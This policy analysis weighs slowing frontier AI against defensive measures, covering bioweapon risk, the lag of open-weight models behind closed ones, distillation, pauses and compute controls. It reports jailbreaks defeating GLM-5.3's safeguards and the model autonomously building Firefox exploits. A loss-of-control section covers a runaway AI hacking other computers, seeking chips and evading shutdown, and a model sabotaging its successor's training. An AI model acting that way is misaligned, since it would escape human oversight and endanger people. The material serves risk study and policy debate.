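Amodei's main objection to the open-weights letter was about biology. He fears that sufficiently capable models could quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take several years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme for developing and supplying Covid-19 vaccines. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered, whereas a software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. The letter doesn't mention biological weapons, and its argument about defenders having comparable models does little to answer Amodei's objection, since a model can speed up a vaccine's design much more than its delivery.

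Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a would-be attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill as well as information, and that governments can make all of these harder to obtain. Their 2026 essay recommends better screening of synthetic DNA orders, tracking access to dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to find the gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, these measures avoid the attack instead of defending against it. They could be in place long before a vaccine, which would make M much shorter than 24 months.

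The dispute is largely about what an attacker still could not get. If Amodei is right that widely available materials would be enough, screening will stop few people. If laboratory skill remains the obstacle, screening and tracking may hold attackers back for years, unless AI models become good enough at teaching that skill. Buyers can also look for a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders. The measures are still worth funding because they would also help against attackers who use no AI, but they don't justify confidence in releasing a model that could guide a novice through the whole process.

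Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, so some of the available time has gone. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were close to giving such help. She suggested stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease outbreaks more widely and working on vaccines that each protect against many viruses. Masks are the quickest of these measures, since a government can buy them years ahead without knowing which virus it will face.

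### Where defence and a slowdown help each other

Slowing AI research and defending against cyberattacks can conflict. A halt to all training would stop improvements to the tools people use to fix software, as the Free Beacon complained. Staged release avoids this conflict because defenders get the stronger model first. Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt that restrictions can gain more than a few months, accept that short delays could help defenders prepare. A few months is a long time when most fixes take weeks or months. A longer slowdown of all frontier development would add less, unless governments used it to fix the systems of the hospitals and small agencies that always patch last.

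Biological defence needs the time gained by a delay much more. A few months of staged release would cover only a small part of a two-year programme, so the case is stronger for both delaying the most dangerous capabilities and starting the defensive work now. Either policy could still crowd out the other politically. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that governments favour restrictions because a president can impose them alone and the burden falls on a few AI companies. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and both writers call the American record on it underwhelming. That is a fair warning against relying on restrictions, but it also counts against their own plan, because a government that can't organise a slowdown among half a dozen companies may also fail to protect thousands of hospitals and water systems.

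Defence is least able to replace a slowdown when the danger is an AI system acting outside human control. The first copy of such a system could be dangerous while still inside the company that built it, so others would have no time to prepare while only a few responsible developers had the capability. Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI to make decisions. A society might notice this in time to correct it, but preparation for a sudden loss of control has to happen before anyone builds the system. Toner, who is fairly hopeful about adapting to misuse, is "much less sanguine" about adapting to machines smarter than people.

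## How far dangerous capabilities have spread

How much time defenders have and how much a slowdown could still prevent both depend on how soon an ability in a leading model appears in one that anyone can download. In the second half of 2026, this took about two to seven months for general ability and hacking, depending on the test. There is much less evidence about biological weapons, and very little about models that companies keep to themselves.

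### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers give the same test to open-weight models and to closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. They take the best open-weight model's score, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases.

For example, Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on a general index of AI capability. By Raschka's count, Anthropic's closed Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. Nobody had published a better open-weight model by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day and falls only when a better open-weight model comes out. An estimate made on release day therefore makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

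Averaging the lag over every day in a period avoids this problem. On an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and May 2026. Because the scores are uncertain, the four-month figure uses a generous rule that counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag rises to six months.

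Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used task length instead, and estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Its data came from METR, which rates a model by the longest task, measured in human working time, that it completes about half the time. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the best closed model can do a job that takes a person twelve hours, the best open-weight model can do one that takes about seven.

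Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It compared older closed models with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had published in June. On 70 short tasks that each tested one hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

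Using different tests, the American testing body CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed its successor, GLM-5.3, slightly further behind. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's model with a closed one from June on three new simulated networks.

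| Date | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | General index (Epoch AI) | 3 months on average |
| January to May 2026 | General index (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Spring 2026 | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Spring 2026 | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.2 (AISI) | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on a simulated network |
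| September 2026 | Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.3 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | General index (Raschka) | 93 days; 177 days for the best American model, Amazon's Ergo |
| December 2026 | Hacking by Kimi K3.1 Pro (AISI) | 4 to 5 months when the weights came out |

### Why the estimates differ

The biggest difference in the table is between public and private tests. Anyone can read the questions in a public test, so developers can train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models do this more than makers of closed models. If so, Epoch AI's average understates the lag.

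Z.ai put GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it 14 percentage points behind Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April, on a well-known public test of fixing software. On a private test, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, it was 38 points behind Mythos Preview and well below even Opus 4.6. The gap may be smaller on the public test partly because the best models get close to a perfect score, which limits how far apart their scores can be.

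Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run an open-weight model through an outside hosting company rather than through its developer, and a badly configured host lowers the scores. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results. It still found a lag of about six months in general ability, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain most of the lag.

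The lag also varies by skill, so a general index is a poor guide to how far a particular dangerous capability has spread. When its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on Raschka's general index but four to five months behind in AISI's hacking tests. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

The figures also show no steady trend. AISI measured a gap in hacking of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, while Epoch's average rose slightly over roughly the same period. An earlier Epoch report, cited by Özcan and colleagues, put the 2024 lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch's later three-month average covers the same year, so the choice of method can affect the figures more than any real change does. Dborin's *Prediction* used one popular index to forecast that an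 open-weight model would match the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

All these estimates show how long open-weight models took to match abilities they now have, but a defender wants to know how long those models will take to match the newest closed model. In December that was Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's index, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody can measure the lag for that score until an open-weight model reaches it.

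### What it takes to run a downloaded model

A person can download a large model in a few hours but may not be able to run it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips, which are made for data centres and cost far more than a home computer. Renting them is much cheaper. AISI calculated that, at developers' advertised prices, one long run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The same run cost about $85 with the closed Opus models.

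Hardware is therefore a minor obstacle for a criminal group and a larger one for someone who wants to work at home without leaving a trace. The obstacle shrinks with time. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip were matching the frontier within a year or less. A capability therefore reaches people who cannot or will not rent a server after a second lag, somewhat longer than the first.

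None of the tests measures the skill, materials and equipment that an attacker needs besides the model.

### Hacking

Anthropic called Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help. It gave the model only to selected defenders, who used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The head start lasted about four months, until Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, concluded that Z.ai's model had strong abilities of the same kind.

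They also found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from this comparison. But AISI, which does neither, had met hardly any resistance from the open-weight models it tested in July.

The best independent evidence is the Firefox experiment by Lee and other researchers at Epoch. They gave GLM-5.3 a version of the browser, a few simple tools and the information public on that version's release date, told it to look for security fixes that had not yet reached users, and left it to work alone (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026). Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to them, but the model recognised them anyway. In each case it produced a web page that could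 read files on the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. The browser has about 200 million users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026).

The published fixes alone were not enough for an attack, because Firefox confines each web page to a sealed-off process that the attack has to escape. To escape, GLM-5.3 used an unpublished flaw, which it found again from scratch each time, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report. Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours. So GLM-5.3 can discover some flaws as well as exploit those that a developer's fixes reveal.

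The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome, but failed. They had warned Mozilla, which closed the unpublished hole in Firefox on 27 October. A stronger model might succeed against Chrome, but in October 2026 a well-defended program could still withstand the best hacking model that anyone could download.

Closed models had done similar work a few months earlier. In June, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on flaws that a developer has already fixed but many users have not yet patched. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview completed all eight of its attacks before any device would have installed the fix automatically. By the end of October, anyone with about $1,000 could attempt this kind of work using a downloaded model.

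#### How much harm has followed

There is less public evidence of harm than of capability. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Lambert thinks events have since tested that prediction. He argued in October that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold as Mythos, and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. He thought that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, there would have been more hacking, but the world would have been "more or less fine". He added that an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to set up a website and bring people to it.

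Lambert admitted to being nervous about this view after a month of serious vulnerability disclosures, and wondered whether "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes that software companies now face. His argument counts against the most alarming forecasts of April. It is weaker evidence about the longer run, because two or three months is a short trial. Victims may take months to notice a break-in and may never learn which model the attacker used, as happened in Taiwan. Defenders were also working unusually hard in those months, which may explain the lack of a disaster as much as the model's limits do.

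People also misuse closed models. Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If closed models already help such groups, open weights add less danger than their capabilities alone would suggest, although the provider of a closed model can cut off a customer it has identified.

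### Biological weapons

Testing whether a model will answer a dangerous question about biology is much easier than testing whether the answer would help anyone build a weapon. CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer, using a private set of sensitive questions. The model answered more often and in more detail than the American models in the test, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded how fully the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether it was right, so useless instructions would have scored the same as correct ones if they were equally detailed.

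General science tests suggest that the answers would often be right. On graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%, which is within the margin of error. On harder science problems, they scored 75% and 83%. Much of the scientific knowledge in frontier models has evidently spread already. But these tests are written exams with short answers, and most of the questions have nothing to do with weapons, so they don't measure whether a model can help a beginner work out why their cell cultures keep dying.

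To measure marginal risk, researchers would have to give one group of novices a model and another only books and the internet, then compare how far each got with practical laboratory tasks. The model would have to be open-weight with its safeguards removed, since a determined attacker would use one like that. CAISI tested every model with its built-in safeguards in place, so even its figures for willingness are a minimum.

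Without such trials, people reason from how far open-weight models lag behind. If OpenAI's models were close to helping novices in 2025, as the company stated, and open-weight models are three to ten months behind in biology too, some open-weight models should be about as capable by now. This is plausible but far from certain. AISI warns against inferring other capabilities from its hacking results, and a developer can leave the most dangerous material out of a model's training.

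People who think this danger is near often cite the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, to which experts from 30 countries contributed. Özcan and colleagues say the report describes a broad consensus that future models would probably give significant help to motivated people with average expertise, including help in creating new pathogens. That was a forecast, and it concerned people who already know some biology. Six months later, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They also warned that, without better tracking, the world might discover that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold only after people had downloaded and misused it.

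### Automated AI research and loss of control

The lag figures all compare open-weight models with closed ones that outsiders could test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after that, the published lag would be three months, although the capability took seven months to spread. The extra four months help defenders only if the company gives them the model or tells them what it can do.

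CAISI's July tests, which included Mythos Preview alongside models on general sale, give some idea of how large the difference can be. In one test, models had to build the most powerful attack they could on part of Chrome, given a known flaw. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, the two best models on sale earned 38% and 41%, and Mythos Preview earned 57%. GLM-5.2 was about twice as far behind the restricted model as behind the public ones. According to AISI, Mythos 5, the closed model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched in December, is not Anthropic's most capable. Outsiders know little about how far ahead the companies' internal models are, partly because of redactions like those in METR's October assessment.

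For automated AI research, though, public models provide some evidence. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about the same general score as Fable 5.1, which gave up on Epoch's test of AI research, and nothing suggests Kimi would do better. Companies might have stronger models in private, but nobody can have downloaded them unless they leaked.

The ability to help with parts of AI research has spread much further. Most of that work is programming, and Mozilla estimates that open-weight models can complete software tasks of a given length a little over four months after closed models can. A small developer can already give many routine jobs to a downloaded model.

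Loss of control is harder to assess, because it depends on what an AI system tends to do as well as what it can do. The swarm of OpenAI agents came from inside a frontier company. But an AI system that escaped its owner's control would probably need to break into other computers, and open-weight models are getting better at that. In July, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model for the first 11 of the 32 steps on AISI's simulated network, then got stuck. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro could match Mythos 5 on networks with stronger security, though neither completed the hardest one.

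Finishing a simulated attack is still far from surviving in the real world. No one was defending the networks in the July tests. A runaway system would also have to find chips to run on and avoid being shut down, and AISI's experiments did not test either.

### A verdict on each danger

| Danger | How far it has spread | What is still scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Widely spread, up to roughly the level of closed models in June 2026 | The abilities of the newest closed models; skill in carrying out a whole attack |
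| Biological weapons | Partly spread: the scientific knowledge is available, but its practical value to a novice is uncertain | Laboratory skill and, perhaps, materials |
| Automated AI research | Not yet spread, apart from help with parts of the work | A system that can do all of it, and the chips to run many copies |
| AI acting outside human control | Not yet spread, though open-weight models have some of the necessary hacking skills | The ability to keep running while people try to stop it |

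The objection's first premise is that people already have models with dangerous capabilities. This is therefore true for hacking but, so far, false for automated AI research. The conclusion about biology is the least certain of the four, and a good trial with novices could shift it in either direction.

The verdicts on automated research and loss of control may soon be out of date. If a company released a model in 2027 that could do all its researchers' work, and open-weight models still trailed by less than a year, people could download a similar model in 2028. Whether the gap would be that small if the leading companies had slowed down is a separate question.

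## Whether slowing the leading developers slows everyone else

Slowing the leaders will also slow followers if they advance mainly by copying, but followers that rely mainly on their own research will keep going and may overtake. The lag figures cannot show how followers would respond to a slowdown, because researchers measured them while the leading American companies were moving at full speed. Other evidence suggests that Chinese developers, the most important followers, do a good deal of both copying and original research, and that a shortage of chips holds them back more than a shortage of ideas.

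### What followers take from the leaders

The AI Futures Project argues that if the United States slowed down alone, China would slow down too. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil, and anyone who stole from an American company would get weaker models and less advanced methods. The group estimates that the American lead is roughly four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because so much Chinese progress comes from American models and discoveries.

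In August 2026 the newsletter writer mtslive argued in *America First* that two popular claims about China are hard to reconcile: that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down, and that Chinese companies owe their progress to copying American models. If Chinese companies do depend on copying, the United States might be able to slow AI worldwide without a treaty. The essay relies on independent AI researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of how much copying and other factors contributed to Kimi K3. mtslive thinks that if Leech is about right, slowing American models would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere, but does not know how confident Leech was and calls the argument speculation. mtslive wants a proper measurement of how much each new foreign model depends on the public abilities of American ones.

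Public release matters because a follower can distil only a model it can query. mtslive therefore imagines American companies holding back China by releasing new capabilities more slowly while continuing their internal research at roughly its present speed. That would preserve the American lead, but it would not help with a danger that starts inside a company, such as a model that sabotages the training of its successor. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule has the opposite weakness, because the public, including anyone who wanted to distil the model, would probably get access to it before developers used it for research.

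There is good evidence that Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale, though most of it comes from Anthropic, which competes with them. In February 2026 Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder. By July it had accused Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and DeepSeek of distillation, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" the country's labs depend on. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut that saves the labs from building their own supply of training data.

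The American company Thinking Machines also copied, using data generated by an earlier Kimi model to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The companies that signed July's open-weights letter asked policymakers not to confuse distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, with theft. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that every major lab uses the technique.

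In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. It lets them build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow, but he argues that they would need American chips to surpass America's models, because China cannot make enough of its own. His argument assumes that the American frontier keeps moving. If it stopped, followers could use distillation to get close to it, then continue from there with whatever chips they had.

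### How much of Kimi K3 was original

Kimi K3 is the best test so far of what a follower can do alone. Moonshot gave it 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, and changed how information moves through the network. The company claims, in an announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*, that these changes, along with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into ability. A developer cannot get a network design by asking a closed model questions, so Moonshot must have developed the design itself or built on published research.

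In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) highlighted another sign of independence. Moonshot had K3 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for AI chips, and reported that it matched or beat the standard compilers in the company's own tests. A follower whose model can improve its own tools depends a little less on tools made by others. Anastasios Angelopoulos, head of the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 was the first real challenge to the idea that Chinese labs only distil American models.

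The dates also suggest that copying is not the whole explanation. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use the model. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). K3 appeared in mid-July. MindStudio, a software vendor, estimates that Moonshot had about 18 days of access to Fable 5, too few for deep distillation.

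MindStudio adds that the most demanding part of modern training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, takes tens of millions of attempts, far more than a company could get from a few million paid requests. But Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges, which is not so far short of that, and Moonshot could have learned from Anthropic's older models for much longer than 18 days.

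Mowshowitz thinks that Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, Anthropic's family of models, but that this is "nothing close to the whole story". He quotes an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind the frontier. Mowshowitz thinks its later training was closer, at least partly because of distillation. If they are right, copying saved Moonshot some months in later training and much less in pretraining.

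Early testers also found K3 oddly weak at hacking for a model so good at programming. This may be because Fable 5 refuses most hacking requests, so a model trained on its answers learns little about hacking. Moonshot may also have left the subject out of its training data, or K3 may have reasoned less well than its test scores suggested. If refusals were the cause, the protection didn't last long, since K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in hacking tests by December.

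In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding lists Chinese dependence on distillation among the Anthropic assumptions he considers unfounded. His rebuttal is thin. He argues that a crackdown could hurt American developers and questions whether a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books should be complaining, but he does not estimate how much Chinese labs copy.

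Moonshot evidently does original work, but that does not mean it could lead, because a follower knows from the leaders' products which goals are achievable, even when it has to find its own way to reach them. Mowshowitz expects a Chinese attempt to take the lead would be difficult and expensive, and would take a while even if American companies paused.

### Why cheaper training helps leaders as well as followers

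Even a follower that copied nothing would eventually match today's best models, because training keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple theoretical model to show how this affects the gap between leaders and followers. A developer spends i dollars on training. The price and speed of chips determine how many calculations, b, the money buys, so b = h(i). The quality of training methods determines the performance, p, that those calculations produce, so p = a(b). Performance is therefore p = a(h(i)), which rises over time for any fixed i as chips and methods improve.

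Pilz and colleagues identify two consequences. The first is the access effect: a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image-recognition model to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The second is the performance effect: the same amount of money buys better performance, so the biggest spenders reach levels that nobody has reached before.

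Suppose a dangerous capability appears once performance passes a certain level. The biggest investor reaches that level first, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual with a small budget. By then the biggest investor's models are far more capable, so the order of the developers has not changed even though the dangerous capability has spread to everyone.

In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone gets improvements at the same time, and that people can use only the AI models they train. They then relax these assumptions. Leaders have increased their spending much faster than others and now keep many of their methods secret, which widens the gap. Published or stolen weights let others skip the cost of training.

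The gap also narrows when leaders reach a ceiling. Programs could already recognise handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improved the leaders' results while others caught up. A legal limit on training would act as a ceiling too, because the leaders could not use better chips and methods to build stronger systems, while followers not covered by the law could. This only partly supports the fear of losing the lead, because in the model, the rate of improvement in chips and methods does not depend on what the leaders do. If the leading companies discover most of the better methods, slowing their research also slows the access effect.

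### How much of a delay reaches the followers

A follower gets a capability as soon as it can either copy the leaders or build the capability alone. In a made-up example, the leaders reach a capability in month 12, followers copy it six months later, and they could have built it alone by month 30.

| Leaders' delay | Leaders reach it | Followers reach it | Followers' delay | Leaders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
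| None | Month 12 | Month 18 | None | 6 months |
| 9 months | Month 21 | Month 27 | 9 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | Month 24 | Month 30 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 18 months | Month 30 | Month 30 | 12 months | None |
| 24 months | Month 36 | Month 30 | 12 months | Followers lead by 6 months |

If the leaders delay by nine months, the followers are also delayed by nine months, from month 18 to month 27. An 18-month delay slows the followers by only 12 months, to month 30, because by then they no longer need anyone to copy. The longer delay also eliminates the leaders' entire lead.

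How much a delay helps depends on the kind of danger. A hacking skill does most harm once many people have it, so the benefit depends on how long the delay keeps followers from acquiring it, which in this example is never more than 12 months. An AI system that could escape human control is dangerous as soon as anyone builds it, and an 18-month delay postpones that moment by the full 18 months.

The AI Futures Project's estimates imply a shorter window for slowing followers. If followers normally trail by about six months and would need about a year to catch up with leaders who had stopped, a delay to the leaders would carry over to followers in full for roughly the first six months, and followers would catch up after twelve.

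Nobody knows when followers could make progress without the leading developers. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that any forecast depends on assumptions about the followers' chips, researchers and help from AI. People who warn that China will take over quickly are in effect assuming an early date, and people who say it only copies are assuming a late one.

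The example also treats the leaders as a single group. If one American company slowed alone, American rivals with similar chips and staff could build the capability soon afterwards without copying anything, so the followers would hardly be delayed. In a June report quoted in Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic accepted that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

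### A pause no longer than the lead

In *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten that summarizes a debate about pausing AI, Scott Alexander describes a way to use this margin, which he calls the Surgical Pause. The leading developers would wait until they are about to build dangerous AI, since safety researchers learn more from advanced models, and then stop for slightly less time than their lead. If China is two years behind, he writes, the right pause seems to be 1.9999 years.

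In the example above, the lead in Alexander's sense is 18 months, the time followers would need on their own from month 12. Someone who used the published lag of six months would pause for much less time than they could without losing the lead. But the last six months of a pause of almost 18 months would not delay the followers. Those months would only give safety researchers longer to work before anyone built the system, and they would shorten the lead.

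Alexander points out that the leaders may not know how large their lead is or when dangerous AI is near. Supporters of the Surgical Pause therefore advise caution about both. The AI Futures Project would correct mistakes along the way by having the United States speed up again if China was about to overtake it. That requires American officials to know how good the best Chinese models are. But Amodei warns that the most dangerous Chinese model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the army.

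Theft could make the lead much shorter. The AI Futures Project writes that American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so racing to build superhuman AI might give it to China almost immediately. In the example, thieves who took the weights after one month would have the capability in month 13. If the leaders instead slowed down for nine months and used the time to secure the weights, they would reach the capability in month 21 and followers would copy it in month 27, making the lead six months instead of one. This is a strong argument for a short slowdown if security improves during it.

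### Where the research could go instead

A slowdown might also help followers manage alone sooner, by sending them people and money. Belrose predicted this in a list that Alexander reproduces. She expected illegal labs to work inside the countries that paused, using chips in countries that had not. She also expected the researchers who cared least about safety to take jobs with foreign companies, possibly remotely, and other governments to spend heavily to get ahead while they could.

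An American company could presumably escape a domestic limit by renting computing capacity abroad, unless the limit applied to the company wherever its chips were. Anthropic's *2028* cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. American export law covers the sale of chips but not their use over the internet.

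Fudan University's analysts argue that no pause could work as intended, because thousands of start-ups, academic labs and open-source groups would remain outside it. Their exclusion matters less for capabilities that need enormous amounts of compute. A researcher who moves abroad can bring ideas to a new employer, but the employer still needs chips to use them. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that people who download a model can use it but not improve on it. He had objected to OpenAI's original plan to publish everything because in 2016 he thought anyone with the right algorithm could become a frontier lab.

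Compute and ideas would also accumulate during a pause. Belrose's argument about a sudden jump concerned the leaders' unused chips, but followers outside the pause could use better chips as soon as they appeared. Alexander thought in 2023 that a pause would slow the discovery of new methods very slightly and chip improvement not at all. Anthropic's *2028* gives a reason to expect a larger effect on methods, since researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to them. If a rule restricted experiments as well as large training runs, fewer untested ideas would therefore accumulate before it ended, though people could still think, publish and run small experiments.

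Alexander also tried changing the assumptions in an online forecasting tool. It then predicted that transformative AI would arrive in 2040. Even with drastic limits on everyone's compute, he could not push the date beyond 2070.

### Chip exports, compute limits and verification

Export controls on chips are meant to slow followers' own development of AI. Anthropic has long favoured them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *2028* cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to the paper, executives at leading Chinese labs call the shortage of compute a main constraint.

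Besides renting capacity abroad, Chinese companies get around the controls by smuggling. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic believes that closing these routes and stopping distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. If so, American companies could slow down for considerably longer without losing their lead.

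Ding objects that the controls also encourage China to develop its own advanced chips and a supply chain that later controls could not affect. He adds that tightening the controls will damage cooperation on safety, especially if governments come to rely on devices built into chips to check compliance with an agreement. A country that plans to slow down alone therefore has good reason to keep the controls, while one that wants a treaty may have to trade them away, as Mallaby proposes.

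Khawam argues that export controls on open-weight models can work only at the right points in the supply chain. Export controls can be imprecise even for a closed model. The June order against Fable 5 was a rule about foreigners, but it also cut off American customers.

The United States also has little control over what Chinese companies release. Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot did not submit K3 for the White House's voluntary 30-day review.

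In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a more general system for halting large training runs. Manufacturers would build limits into chips, and a global registry would record where the chips went. Sellers would have to check who was buying or renting them. Governments would restrict exports and, if necessary, production. Inspectors would examine supply chains and usage records. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready.

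Any fixed limit on compute also weakens as training methods improve. The compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 calculations to train would take one-sixteenth as many three years later, so its developer could stay far below a limit of 10^25. Language models may improve at a different rate. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly revise the limit, lowering it when a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute. Each reduction would bring more developers under the rules, which is the widening surveillance that Toner warned of.

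Verification is the weakest part of any international slowdown. Anthropic's June report, as Goldstein quotes it, points out that past arms-control agreements took decades to build and that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside companies would be enough to enforce an American law. For an agreement between countries, it wants equipment in data centres, such as network traffic monitors, and early action to stop chips from disappearing into "dark compute", its term for computing power outside any agreement. Without that preparation, it thinks each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while to convince the other that it was complying.

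### Whether open weights slow the frontier

Some people argue that open-weight models themselves slow AI research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, called them "inherently decelerationist" in a post on 17 July 2026, the day after K3's launch. He meant that they discourage investment in the next generation of frontier models. In an earlier essay, quoted by Willison (2026), he explains that a company has to earn back the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and prices and profits fall. Building a frontier model is therefore less profitable the sooner a cheap equivalent appears.

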